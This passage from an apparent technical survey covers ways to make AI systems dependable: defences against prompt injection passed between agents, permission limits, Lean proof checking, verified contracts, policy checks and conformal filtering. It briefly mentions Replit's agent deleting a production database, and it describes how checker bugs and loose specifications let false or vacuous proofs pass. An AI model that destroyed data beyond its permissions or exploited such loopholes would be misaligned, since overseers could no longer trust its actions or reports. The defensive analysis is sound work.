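CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when several agents work together. An agent often passes on a task by sending a message to another agent, which treats the message as its user's instructions. If the message includes text from an outside document, the second agent treats any injection in that text as an instruction instead of data. The system as a whole then breaks CaMeL's rules even though each agent follows them. The team proves that, under a mild assumption, this weakness exists in any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

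Their remedy sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. The remedy reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models. The team ran these tests without policies on data, so the results cover hijacked actions but not leaks through permitted ones.

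Other designs relax the separation so that the agent can respond to what it finds. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the outside data and sends short hints to a second agent, the only one that can take sensitive actions. A detector screens each hint. The paper describes the result as secure by design, but states that this assumes attackers will find it hard to write an injection that fits in a hint, evades the detector and still works. That assumption about how models behave may be true of current models, but a better attack could refute it, whereas CaMeL's separation does not depend on how persuasive the injected text is.

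### Permissions in ordinary code

The simplest restrictions leave the model out of the decision. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a customer-support system in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. Jev may misunderstand the customer, but it cannot approve a refund above the limit.

The invoice company could write its payment function so that it accepts a supplier's number but no bank account. The function would look up the account in the approved list itself, and refuse any invoice that the ledger shows as paid. Neither a misreading nor an injected instruction could then cause a payment to an account outside the list. This depends on the list, the ledger and the function being correct, and on the agent having no other route to the bank. The model could still choose the wrong approved supplier.

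Several tools let developers write such limits without building them into each function. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists Progent, which restricts each tool call to the least authority the task needs, and AgentSpec, a small language for rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Task Shield, by contrast, checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. On AgentDojo, 2.07% of attacks got past Task Shield, and agents completed 69.79% of tasks.

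An operating system can close off the other routes. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs agents on seL4, an operating-system core with machine-checked proofs of correctness. seL4 blocks any access the agent isn't explicitly permitted. The team tested agents using gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, on 249 attack cases in banking and workplace messaging. When the agents had permission to call every function, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases on seL4, compared with 52% on an ordinary system. The proofs offered almost no protection there because the attacks used functions the agents were allowed to call.

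A developer therefore has to decide which permissions each task needs. Replit's assistant could not have deleted the production database if its account had lacked permission to delete anything. But an agent whose job includes deleting old records needs some permission to delete, so the developer has to write a rule specifying which records it may delete.

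## Checking answers with proofs and formal rules

Limits on what a system may output or do can't show that a permitted answer is correct. For that, the model has to supply evidence along with its answer. Suppose someone asks whether 1,022,117 is prime, and the model replies that it equals 1,009 × 1,013. Anyone with a calculator can check this in seconds. The check works whether the model reasoned well, guessed or tried to deceive, because wrong factors won't multiply to 1,022,117.

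The model that searches for evidence can be very large and unreliable, as long as the program that checks the evidence is sound. If a model searching for a number's factors finds none, the number may be prime or the model may have missed them, so the system has to keep searching or abstain.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof extends this arrangement to any claim that people can state in formal logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, nearly always by computer. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

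```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ i, a = 2 * i) (hb : ∃ j, b = 2 * j) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨i + j, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. They take two whole numbers, a and b, assume that each is twice some whole number, and claim that a + b is too. The other three lines are the proof, which calls the two halves i and j and offers i + j as half of the sum. A model might arrive at it as follows:

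1. The model first proposes i × j as half of the sum. Lean replies with an error message, because it can't show that a + b equals 2 × (i × j).
2. The model reads the message and tries i + j. A built-in procedure called `omega` works out the arithmetic.
3. Lean expands the short proof into a complete one, with every step spelled out in its basic logic.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks each of those steps and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

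Only the kernel has to be correct. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty argument, the kernel would reject it, just as it would reject one from the model. The check must also reject two shortcuts that Lean allows for legitimate use: `sorry`, which marks a gap to fill in later, and new axioms, which assume something without proof.

Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most purposes. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean's mathematical library contains nearly 300,000 proved theorems that people and models can build on instead of starting from scratch each time.

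### More attempts without more false acceptances

Suppose a model makes independent attempts to prove a theorem, each with a 1% chance of producing a valid proof. Suppose it also tries to prove a false statement, which has no valid proof. The table compares a sound checker with one that wrongly accepts one attempt in 1,000.

| Attempts | True theorem: sound checker accepts a proof | False statement: sound checker accepts a "proof" | False statement: flawed checker accepts a "proof" |
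|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0% | 10% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0% | 63% |

Enough retries will eventually produce a false answer that the flawed checker accepts, which limits what retries can achieve. Extra compute with the sound checker can only add correct answers, and if a problem is beyond the model's ability, more attempts cost money but do no other harm. The start-up Harmonic built its Aristotle system around this split between model and checker, and in 2025 the system produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

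This holds only if the checker is sound and the formal statement matches the intended claim. A long search can return anything the checker accepts. If the checker's kernel has a bug, or the statement has a loophole, exploiting it may be easier than finding a real proof.

### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1. Kumar had produced it with help from AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition, which made it possible to prove anything. Lean's developers, whom de Moura leads, had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report.

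People who need more assurance run a proof through a second, independently written checker. The main one, nanoda, made the check that the official kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both the kernel's bug and nanoda's. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied the design of that part.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argued that second checkers aren't worthwhile, and knew of no case in which one had caught an unsound proof that the kernel had accepted. But two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught every one it found. This suggests that the kernel and nanoda mostly fail in different places, unlike the programs in the N-version experiments, though Paulson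 may still be right about ordinary use because these bugs came from a deliberate search.

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. In October, Lean began to include a proof-checking kernel called con-leche that comes with such a proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that turns it into machine code, so Breitner also had AI translate the kernel into a second programming language. A compiler bug could then let a false proof through only if both compilers had it. Con-leche can check Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

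Trusting con-leche's proof requires trusting Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and assuming that set theory is consistent. Relying on the kernel is a little circular, but both assumptions are far safer than assuming that anything a language model writes is correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone told it to.

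### The 722 OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code; none of the three withdrawn ones did.

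This is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks. The withdrawals trace back to one mistake, and since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have been in one of those. The better reason to trust the checked results is that a kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign.

Lean can only check what the code contains. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem.

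Even when the code states the main theorem, someone has to check that it does so correctly. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. As of mid-November, nobody had done these checks systematically, though Xena saw no reason to expect them to fail.

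### Statements that are too strong or too weak

Xena illustrates the difficulty with a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

One Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error is fairly harmless because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement, so the proof search fails and eventually someone looks for the reason.

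A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the line also required n to be less than 3, no value of n would meet both conditions, and a trivial proof would pass. Such a proof, which logicians call *vacuous*, is valid but establishes nothing about Fermat's equation.

A Lean expert can find a mistake in a one-line statement by reading it, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. In Xena's view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable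 evidence against definitions that make the theorem false, but not against definitions that make it too easy to prove.

The risk is greater when the model also writes the statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's tool translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof. A separate checker then verifies every step. The checker has no access to what the mathematician meant, so a person has to compare the translation with the original problem.

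A formal proof may also use a different argument from the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem can still be correct, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

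Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve. A mathematician can still settle what a single statement means, but the theorem suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a program that certifies every translation.

### Programs that come with a contract

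The same method works for software. A programmer writes a *contract*, which specifies what a routine may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. The model writes the routine and a proof that it meets the contract. Tests cover a sample of inputs, but the proof covers all of them. Here is a contract for a sorting routine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker:

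```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The second line requires the output to be in ascending order. The third requires it to contain the same elements as the input, with the same number of copies of each. Without the third line, a model could write a routine that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the checker would accept the routine.

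Some omissions are harder to notice. If the third line compared the elements but ignored repeats, the routine could turn the payments 1,580, 420 and 1,580 into 420 and 1,580 and still pass, leaving one supplier unpaid. A contract can also be vacuous. If it assumes that the input has fewer than zero elements, no input qualifies, so any routine passes.

Success rates depend heavily on the language. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which checks Rust programs), and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Dafny does find more of the proof automatically. These results are over a year old, and proofs that models have since written in Lean suggest that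 current figures would be much higher.

Writing a specification is a separate skill from proving that code meets it. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing specifications, code and proofs for 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model at the time completed fewer than 5% of the proofs, and only about half of its specifications were right, meaning that they allowed every correct output and excluded the wrong ones. The proof rate should rise with better models, and Lean's kernel will reject any invalid proof, but no automatic check catches a wrong specification.

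Companies have begun to use such proofs on software that handles money. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits of the Miden VM, software that runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that they ran correctly. Over six months, the firm's AI agents built several analysis tools and a Lean model of how the machine executes instructions. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about a large part of Miden's core library. The tools also exposed faults, including one that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal customers' funds. The proofs apply to the Lean model, so they protect users only to the extent that the model matches the actual machine.

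Developers can test a contract before relying on it by checking that it rejects outputs they know are wrong, such as the empty list. This only finds loopholes that somebody thought of. For example, the invoice company might prove that its program never approves more than 10,000 with a single signature. If a supplier splits a bill for 12,000 into two bills for 6,000, the program will approve both with one signature each, which complies with the contract but isn't what its writer intended.

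### Models that prove each answer

A verified program needs one proof that covers every input. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network, but the network can still try to prove its answers one at a time. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model *self-proving* if, on most inputs, it gives the correct answer and convinces a fixed verifier that it is correct. The verifier may ask the model several questions before it decides. It must also be sound, which means that it rejects wrong answers on every input and from every possible model, apart from a small chance of error that the designer can set in advance.

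They tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. The model has to add two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, such that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that the equation holds. These checks prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left side of the equation. It therefore divides 53 and can't be larger than 53.

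A small language model trained only to give the answer was right almost every time, but it offered no proof. Training on examples of successful proofs produced a model that proved about 60% of its answers. Further training that rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its proof raised this to about 78%. The highest rate, 96%, came from training on examples that included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

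Training therefore affects only how many proved answers a self-proving model gives. Bad training lowers that number, and sabotage can at worst lower it to zero. The method needs a problem with an efficient verifier. Many arithmetic problems have one, but there is none for judging whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is reasonable.

### Company policies as logic

Company policies fall in between. They are written in ordinary language, but much of their content is rules. AWS tries to apply formal proof to these documents with its Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with such rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works.

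In the first stage, which happens once for each policy, language models split the document into passages and translate each one into variables and logical rules. For example, a policy that charges 75% of the regular fee in the low season becomes a rule that if `isLowSeason` is true, `admissionFee` equals 0.75 × `baseFee`. Software checks for contradictory rules and unused variables. Experts can read the rules in structured English, correct them and try them on test cases.

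The second stage happens for every answer:

1. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises P, the facts of the case, and a conclusion C, the claim to check.
2. The service works out what share of the translations imply that C follows from P. By default, all three have to agree.
3. A *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once, tests the claim against the policy rules M. If M, P and the opposite of C can't all be true, then C must follow from M and P.

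The service returns one of these verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the policy and the facts |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translation, or too complex | The service couldn't put the text into logic |

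The "Impossible" verdict guards against vacuous proofs. Any claim can be proved from contradictory premises, so without this verdict the service would approve every claim about a customer whose stated facts contradict the policy.

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can also buy credits worth $1 for 60 cents each and use them for up to half the price, but they then get a smaller discount of 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The total is $35.75 without credits but about $35.34 with 15 credits, so the senior has enough. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

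### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues evaluated the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of answers derived from questions about British government policies. Of the 1,689 answers it judged, 1,131 were correct and 558 were not. The table compares three settings of the service with language models acting as judges:

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
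|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

In the paper, "soundness" means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, rather than a false acceptance rate of zero. At the default setting, 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. A checker that approves nothing would score 100%. One that approved 30 answers at random and rejected the rest would also have scored about 99.4%, although a third of its approvals would have been wrong.

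The share of approvals that were wrong, 5.6% or about one in 18, is more informative for someone who relies on an approval. The service also failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, so it confirmed only about 15% of them. An and colleagues chose this trade-off because they wanted above all to avoid false approvals.

The single judge in the last row approved nearly four times as many correct answers as the service, and only a slightly larger share of its approvals were wrong. The service had just ten wrong approvals, so the difference in those shares could easily be due to chance.

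The test set also contained many more wrong answers than a good chatbot would give. If 95% of answers were correct and the checkers behaved as they did in the test, about 0.6% of the service's approvals would be wrong, compared with 0.8% of the judge's. The service would approve 14% of all answers, and the judge would approve 53%. The service does have the advantage of identifying the policy rules behind a verdict, so an auditor can check the reasoning.

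### Certain logic, measured translation

The solver's result is as certain as the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. "Valid" means that the conclusion follows from the rules and the claim as translated. The ten wrong approvals presumably came from mistakes in translating the policy or the answers, or in the test set's labels. No kernel checks the translation, so the developers can only measure how often it goes wrong on examples, and that rate may differ for another company's policy.

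Repeated translation is a form of voting. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct ones from 317 to 169. The remaining mistakes are ones on which all three models agree. All the translations also use the same policy rules, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in the rules.

AWS's advertising blurs the difference. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), an Amazon scientist who co-wrote the paper says that the feature "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". The paper reports that figure for soundness, as it defines the term. Accuracy, the share of answers that the service classified correctly, was 42.4% at the default setting because the service withheld approval from so many correct answers. AWS's *Prove it part 2* adds that the service "never asserts something it cannot prove". That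 is true of the translated claim, but customers read the original claim, which the translation may not match.

The service can also send its objections back to the chatbot, which then rewrites its answer. This should recover some of the lost yield, but with a false acceptance rate of 1.8%, each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to be approved. If a chatbot rewrote a wrong answer ten times without fixing it, and the attempts were independent, the chance that the service would approve at least one version would be about 17%.

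General fact-checking is even harder. A company policy is already a list of rules, but news reports and scientific papers contain vague claims, exceptions and disagreements that are hard to translate into logic. Kekatos and colleagues found that fact-checking lacks a stated criterion for entailment. Automated Reasoning checks have one, but they take the facts of the case as given. If a 40-year-old customer claims to be 70, the solver will apply the rules correctly but wrongly report that the customer qualifies for the senior discount.

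## Statistical guarantees from filtering and abstaining

Formal rules don't capture some mistakes, such as an explanation that misrepresents the spending policy. A developer can still get a statistical guarantee against these mistakes if auditors mark the bad explanations in a few hundred examples. The guarantee holds for any model, even one with poor confidence scores, but only on average over many requests. The system usually meets it by deleting text or declining to answer, and has to do so more often when its confidence scores are worse.

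### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the invoice company wants a model to identify which of the policy's eight sections applies to an invoice. The model gives each section a probability, but nobody knows whether to trust these numbers. *Split conformal prediction* turns them into a list of sections that includes the right one at a chosen rate, here 95%:

1. Experts label the correct section for n = 99 past invoices that played no part in the model's training.
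2. The developer gives each of these invoices a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct section. A high score means the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05, this is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th score.
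4. For a new invoice, the system lists every section whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the 95th score is 0.88, it lists every section with a probability of at least 12%.

We can see why this works by ranking the score of the new invoice's correct section with the other 99. If the invoices are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The list includes the correct section whenever the new score has a rank of 95 or less, which has probability 95/100. For other values of n and α, the probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

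This argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate. An inaccurate model produces high scores, which lead to a high threshold and long lists. If ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is larger than n, no such score exists and the system has to list all eight sections. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 labelled examples and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 examples, about one calibration set in 40 would produce a threshold so low that the true rate is under 90%. Larger sets reduce this variation.

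The company would probably like to act automatically whenever the list contains only one section. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) warns that the guarantee doesn't directly apply to lists selected this way. Out of 1,000 invoices, about 50 will have lists that omit the correct section. If 600 of the lists contain a single section and all 50 incorrect lists are among them, 8.3% of the automatic decisions will be wrong.

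### Filtering an answer claim by claim

A system can't list every acceptable paragraph. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method to text by deleting doubtful claims instead, and called the result *conformal factuality*. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into claims that someone can check separately. For example, "The invoice is for 1,580 and falls due on 31 December" becomes one claim about the amount and another about the date.
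2. A scoring function estimates how likely each claim is to be true, for instance by counting how often it recurs when the model answers the same question again.
3. For each answer in the calibration set, annotators mark the false claims, and the developer finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all of them.
4. The developer sorts these cutoffs and takes number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold.
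5. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores below the threshold.

By the same ranking argument, the threshold is high enough for the new answer with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the remaining text contains no false claims.

When the model makes confident mistakes, the filter has to remove more true claims. Suppose an explanation for the auditors makes two true claims, scored 0.95 and 0.70, and a false one scored 0.80. The cutoff has to be above 0.80 to remove the false claim, so it also removes the true claim scored 0.70. If many calibration answers are like this, the filter will delete a large share of the true claims in future answers. When the score is based on repetition, a false claim that the model repeats in every sample gets the highest possible score. Such a claim also defeats a plurality vote.

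### How much text survives

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès applied the filter to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. At a target of 90%, the filter kept only 24% of claims on average. They then combined four confidence signals, including how often a claim recurs and the model's own rating of it, and trained the weights to keep as many claims as possible. This raised the share of claims kept to 39%.

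In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on long descriptions of people, cities, films and other subjects. Even at a target of 80%, the filter deleted more than 80% of the correct claims. Long answers are especially hard to filter because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each of 24 claims is independently true 97% of the time, all 24 are true only 48% of the time.

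A stronger model needs less filtering. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) used GPT-5-mini to solve 202 competition mathematics problems, and 81% of its solutions contained no errors. The filter therefore didn't need to delete anything to meet targets below about 81%. Deletions begin when the target exceeds the model's own rate of error-free solutions, as it must in a high-reliability mode.

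| Study | Text | Target | Claims kept by the basic filter | Claims kept by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and colleagues | Medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 24% | 39% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Descriptions by Mistral 7B | 80% | 10–19%, depending on the subject | 8–19% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Descriptions by Gemma-3 12B | 80% | 12–21% | 11–21% |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues | Mathematics by GPT-5-mini | 97% | 10% | 24% |

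Rubashevskii and colleagues designed their version to even out error rates between subjects, so it wasn't meant to keep more text.

Another option is to lower the guarantee level when filtering would otherwise delete too much of an answer. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering removed nearly all of its answer at a 90% guarantee but almost none at 63%. Cherian and colleagues' system chooses a level for each question that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, and tells the user that level. In the medical test, the stated levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual rates.

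A high-reliability mode could instead use this method to deliver only answers whose stated level is above a fixed minimum. Cherian and colleagues' guarantee can hold separately for each range of stated levels, so selecting answers by level would not invalidate it. But in the medical test, with 70% of the text preserved, a minimum of 95% would have blocked every answer.

### Steps that depend on each other

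Deleting a claim can leave later ones without support. In the standard proof that √2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" makes sense only if the reader has already seen "p² = 2q²". Rubin-Toles and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with *coherent factuality*. Their method graphs which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step relies on.

The original version scores steps mainly by how often they recur across samples, which penalizes correct but unusual reasoning. In one problem, GPT-5-mini used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that rarely appeared in repeated attempts. All 12 steps were correct, but at a target of 94% the filter deleted every one. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a score that also uses a step's position in the graph and its consistency with earlier steps, and their filter kept nine of the 12.

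At a 97% target, the new score raised the average number of steps kept from 0.73 to 1.76 out of about 7.3, and the actual rate of error-free results was within half a percentage point of the target. At 98% and 99%, the filter deleted everything because the calibration data contained too few flawed solutions to locate a threshold. A standard classifier trained to predict which steps were correct also kept almost nothing at strict targets. It was probably accurate on most steps but assigned high confidence to a few false ones, which set the threshold.

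### Choosing among whole answers

Even a coherent fragment of a solution may stop before the final answer. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid this by accepting or rejecting whole answers. Their system samples 20 answers to a question, has another model rate every claim, and multiplies each answer's ratings to get its score. It then picks at random from a pool containing the answers whose scores pass a threshold and an "I don't know" that is always included.

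In the experiments, "I don't know" had a fixed weight of 10%, and the 20 answers shared the other 90%. If a share q of the answers passes, the chance of abstaining is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

The system abstains 10% of the time when all the answers pass, 18% when half do, 69% when one in 20 does, and 100% when none do. It therefore abstains mostly on hard questions, but also on a tenth of the easiest ones.

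The team sets the threshold by *conformal risk control*, which bounds an average loss instead of the chance of an error. The loss for each case lies between 0 and 1, and might be the share of the passing answers that are wrong. The developer chooses the least strict threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new case. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the total loss may be at most 4. If every loss is 0 or 1, that means at most four errors among the 99 cases, which matches the 95th score in the earlier example.

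Risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. This condition can fail here because a stricter threshold may remove a correct answer while the wrong ones still pass. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore assign each threshold the highest loss found at that threshold or any stricter one.

In tests with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on biographies and competition mathematics, the new method and claim filtering both met their targets. On the mathematics problems, filtering left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% or more, while the solutions that the new method delivered became more complete as the target rose. On the biographies, the language model judging the results rated heavily cut answers above refusals, so filtering scored better overall.

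Other methods return several answers and guarantee only that at least one is correct. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) tested this in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, using school arithmetic problems with five sampled answers each and a target of 95%. A single threshold kept an average of 4.7 of the five answers. Their version, which adapts the threshold to each problem's difficulty, kept 2.4, and 94.8% of its sets contained a correct answer. But the single answer that the scoring model ranked highest was correct 96.4% of the time, so a user who needed one answer would have done better to take that.

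### Wrong answers among requests and among answers

An error bound can cover all requests or only the ones that a system answers, and the two can be far apart:

share of answers that are wrong = share of requests answered wrongly / share of requests answered.

If a system answers 5% of all requests wrongly, the first share depends on how often it answers:

| Answers given per 1,000 requests | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong |
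|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |

A system can meet the bound on all requests even if it cannot recognize its own mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong on a quarter of all questions. If it answers a random fifth of requests and refuses the rest, only 5% of requests get a wrong answer, but a quarter of its answers are still wrong. In the Princeton airline tests, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures, so abstaining based on it would have worked much like this random refusal.

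A filter that deletes every claim in an answer is also abstaining, and conformal factuality counts this as a success because an empty answer contains no false claims. If a filter with a 90% target empties 60% of the answers, up to a quarter of the rest can contain a false claim.

| Method | What it bounds | How it counts an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality, including the adaptive version by Rubashevskii and colleagues | Share of all requests that get an answer with a false claim | Success |
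| Cherian and colleagues | The same share, within chosen groups and at stated levels | Success |
| Emmenegger and colleagues | Average loss over all requests | Success |
| Ye and colleagues | Share of all requests for which no returned answer is correct | Failure |
| Xu and colleagues | Share of given answers that are wrong | Leaves it out |

The last method comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They argue that the error rate among given answers is more useful, since anyone can see whether a system has answered. Their system measures the model's uncertainty about each answer and abstains above a threshold, which it sets by the conformal formula so that it answers a chosen share of questions. Bayes' rule then gives

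chance that a given answer is correct = (share of correct answers that pass) × (model's accuracy) / (share of all answers that pass).

If the model answers 60% of questions correctly and the filter passes half of its answers, including 75% of the correct ones, then 90% of the answers that pass are correct (0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.9).

The weak point is that Xu and colleagues treat the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, which makes their result an estimate rather than a strict bound. If a model gets 60 out of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Their best version also averaged only 75% correct answers across six datasets, far below what a high-reliability mode would need.

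Any system can meet a bound on wrong answers as a share of all requests by refusing everything, but some models may be unable to meet a strict bound on the error rate among the answers they give. If a model's most confident answers are still wrong 10% of the time, no confidence threshold will bring that rate down to 1%. Developers can check whether a system meets such a bound by counting errors among delivered answers in a separate test, which bounds the error rate of the whole pipeline.

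### Why models guess

Abstention works better when a model's confidence reflects what it knows, but ordinary training and testing discourage this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

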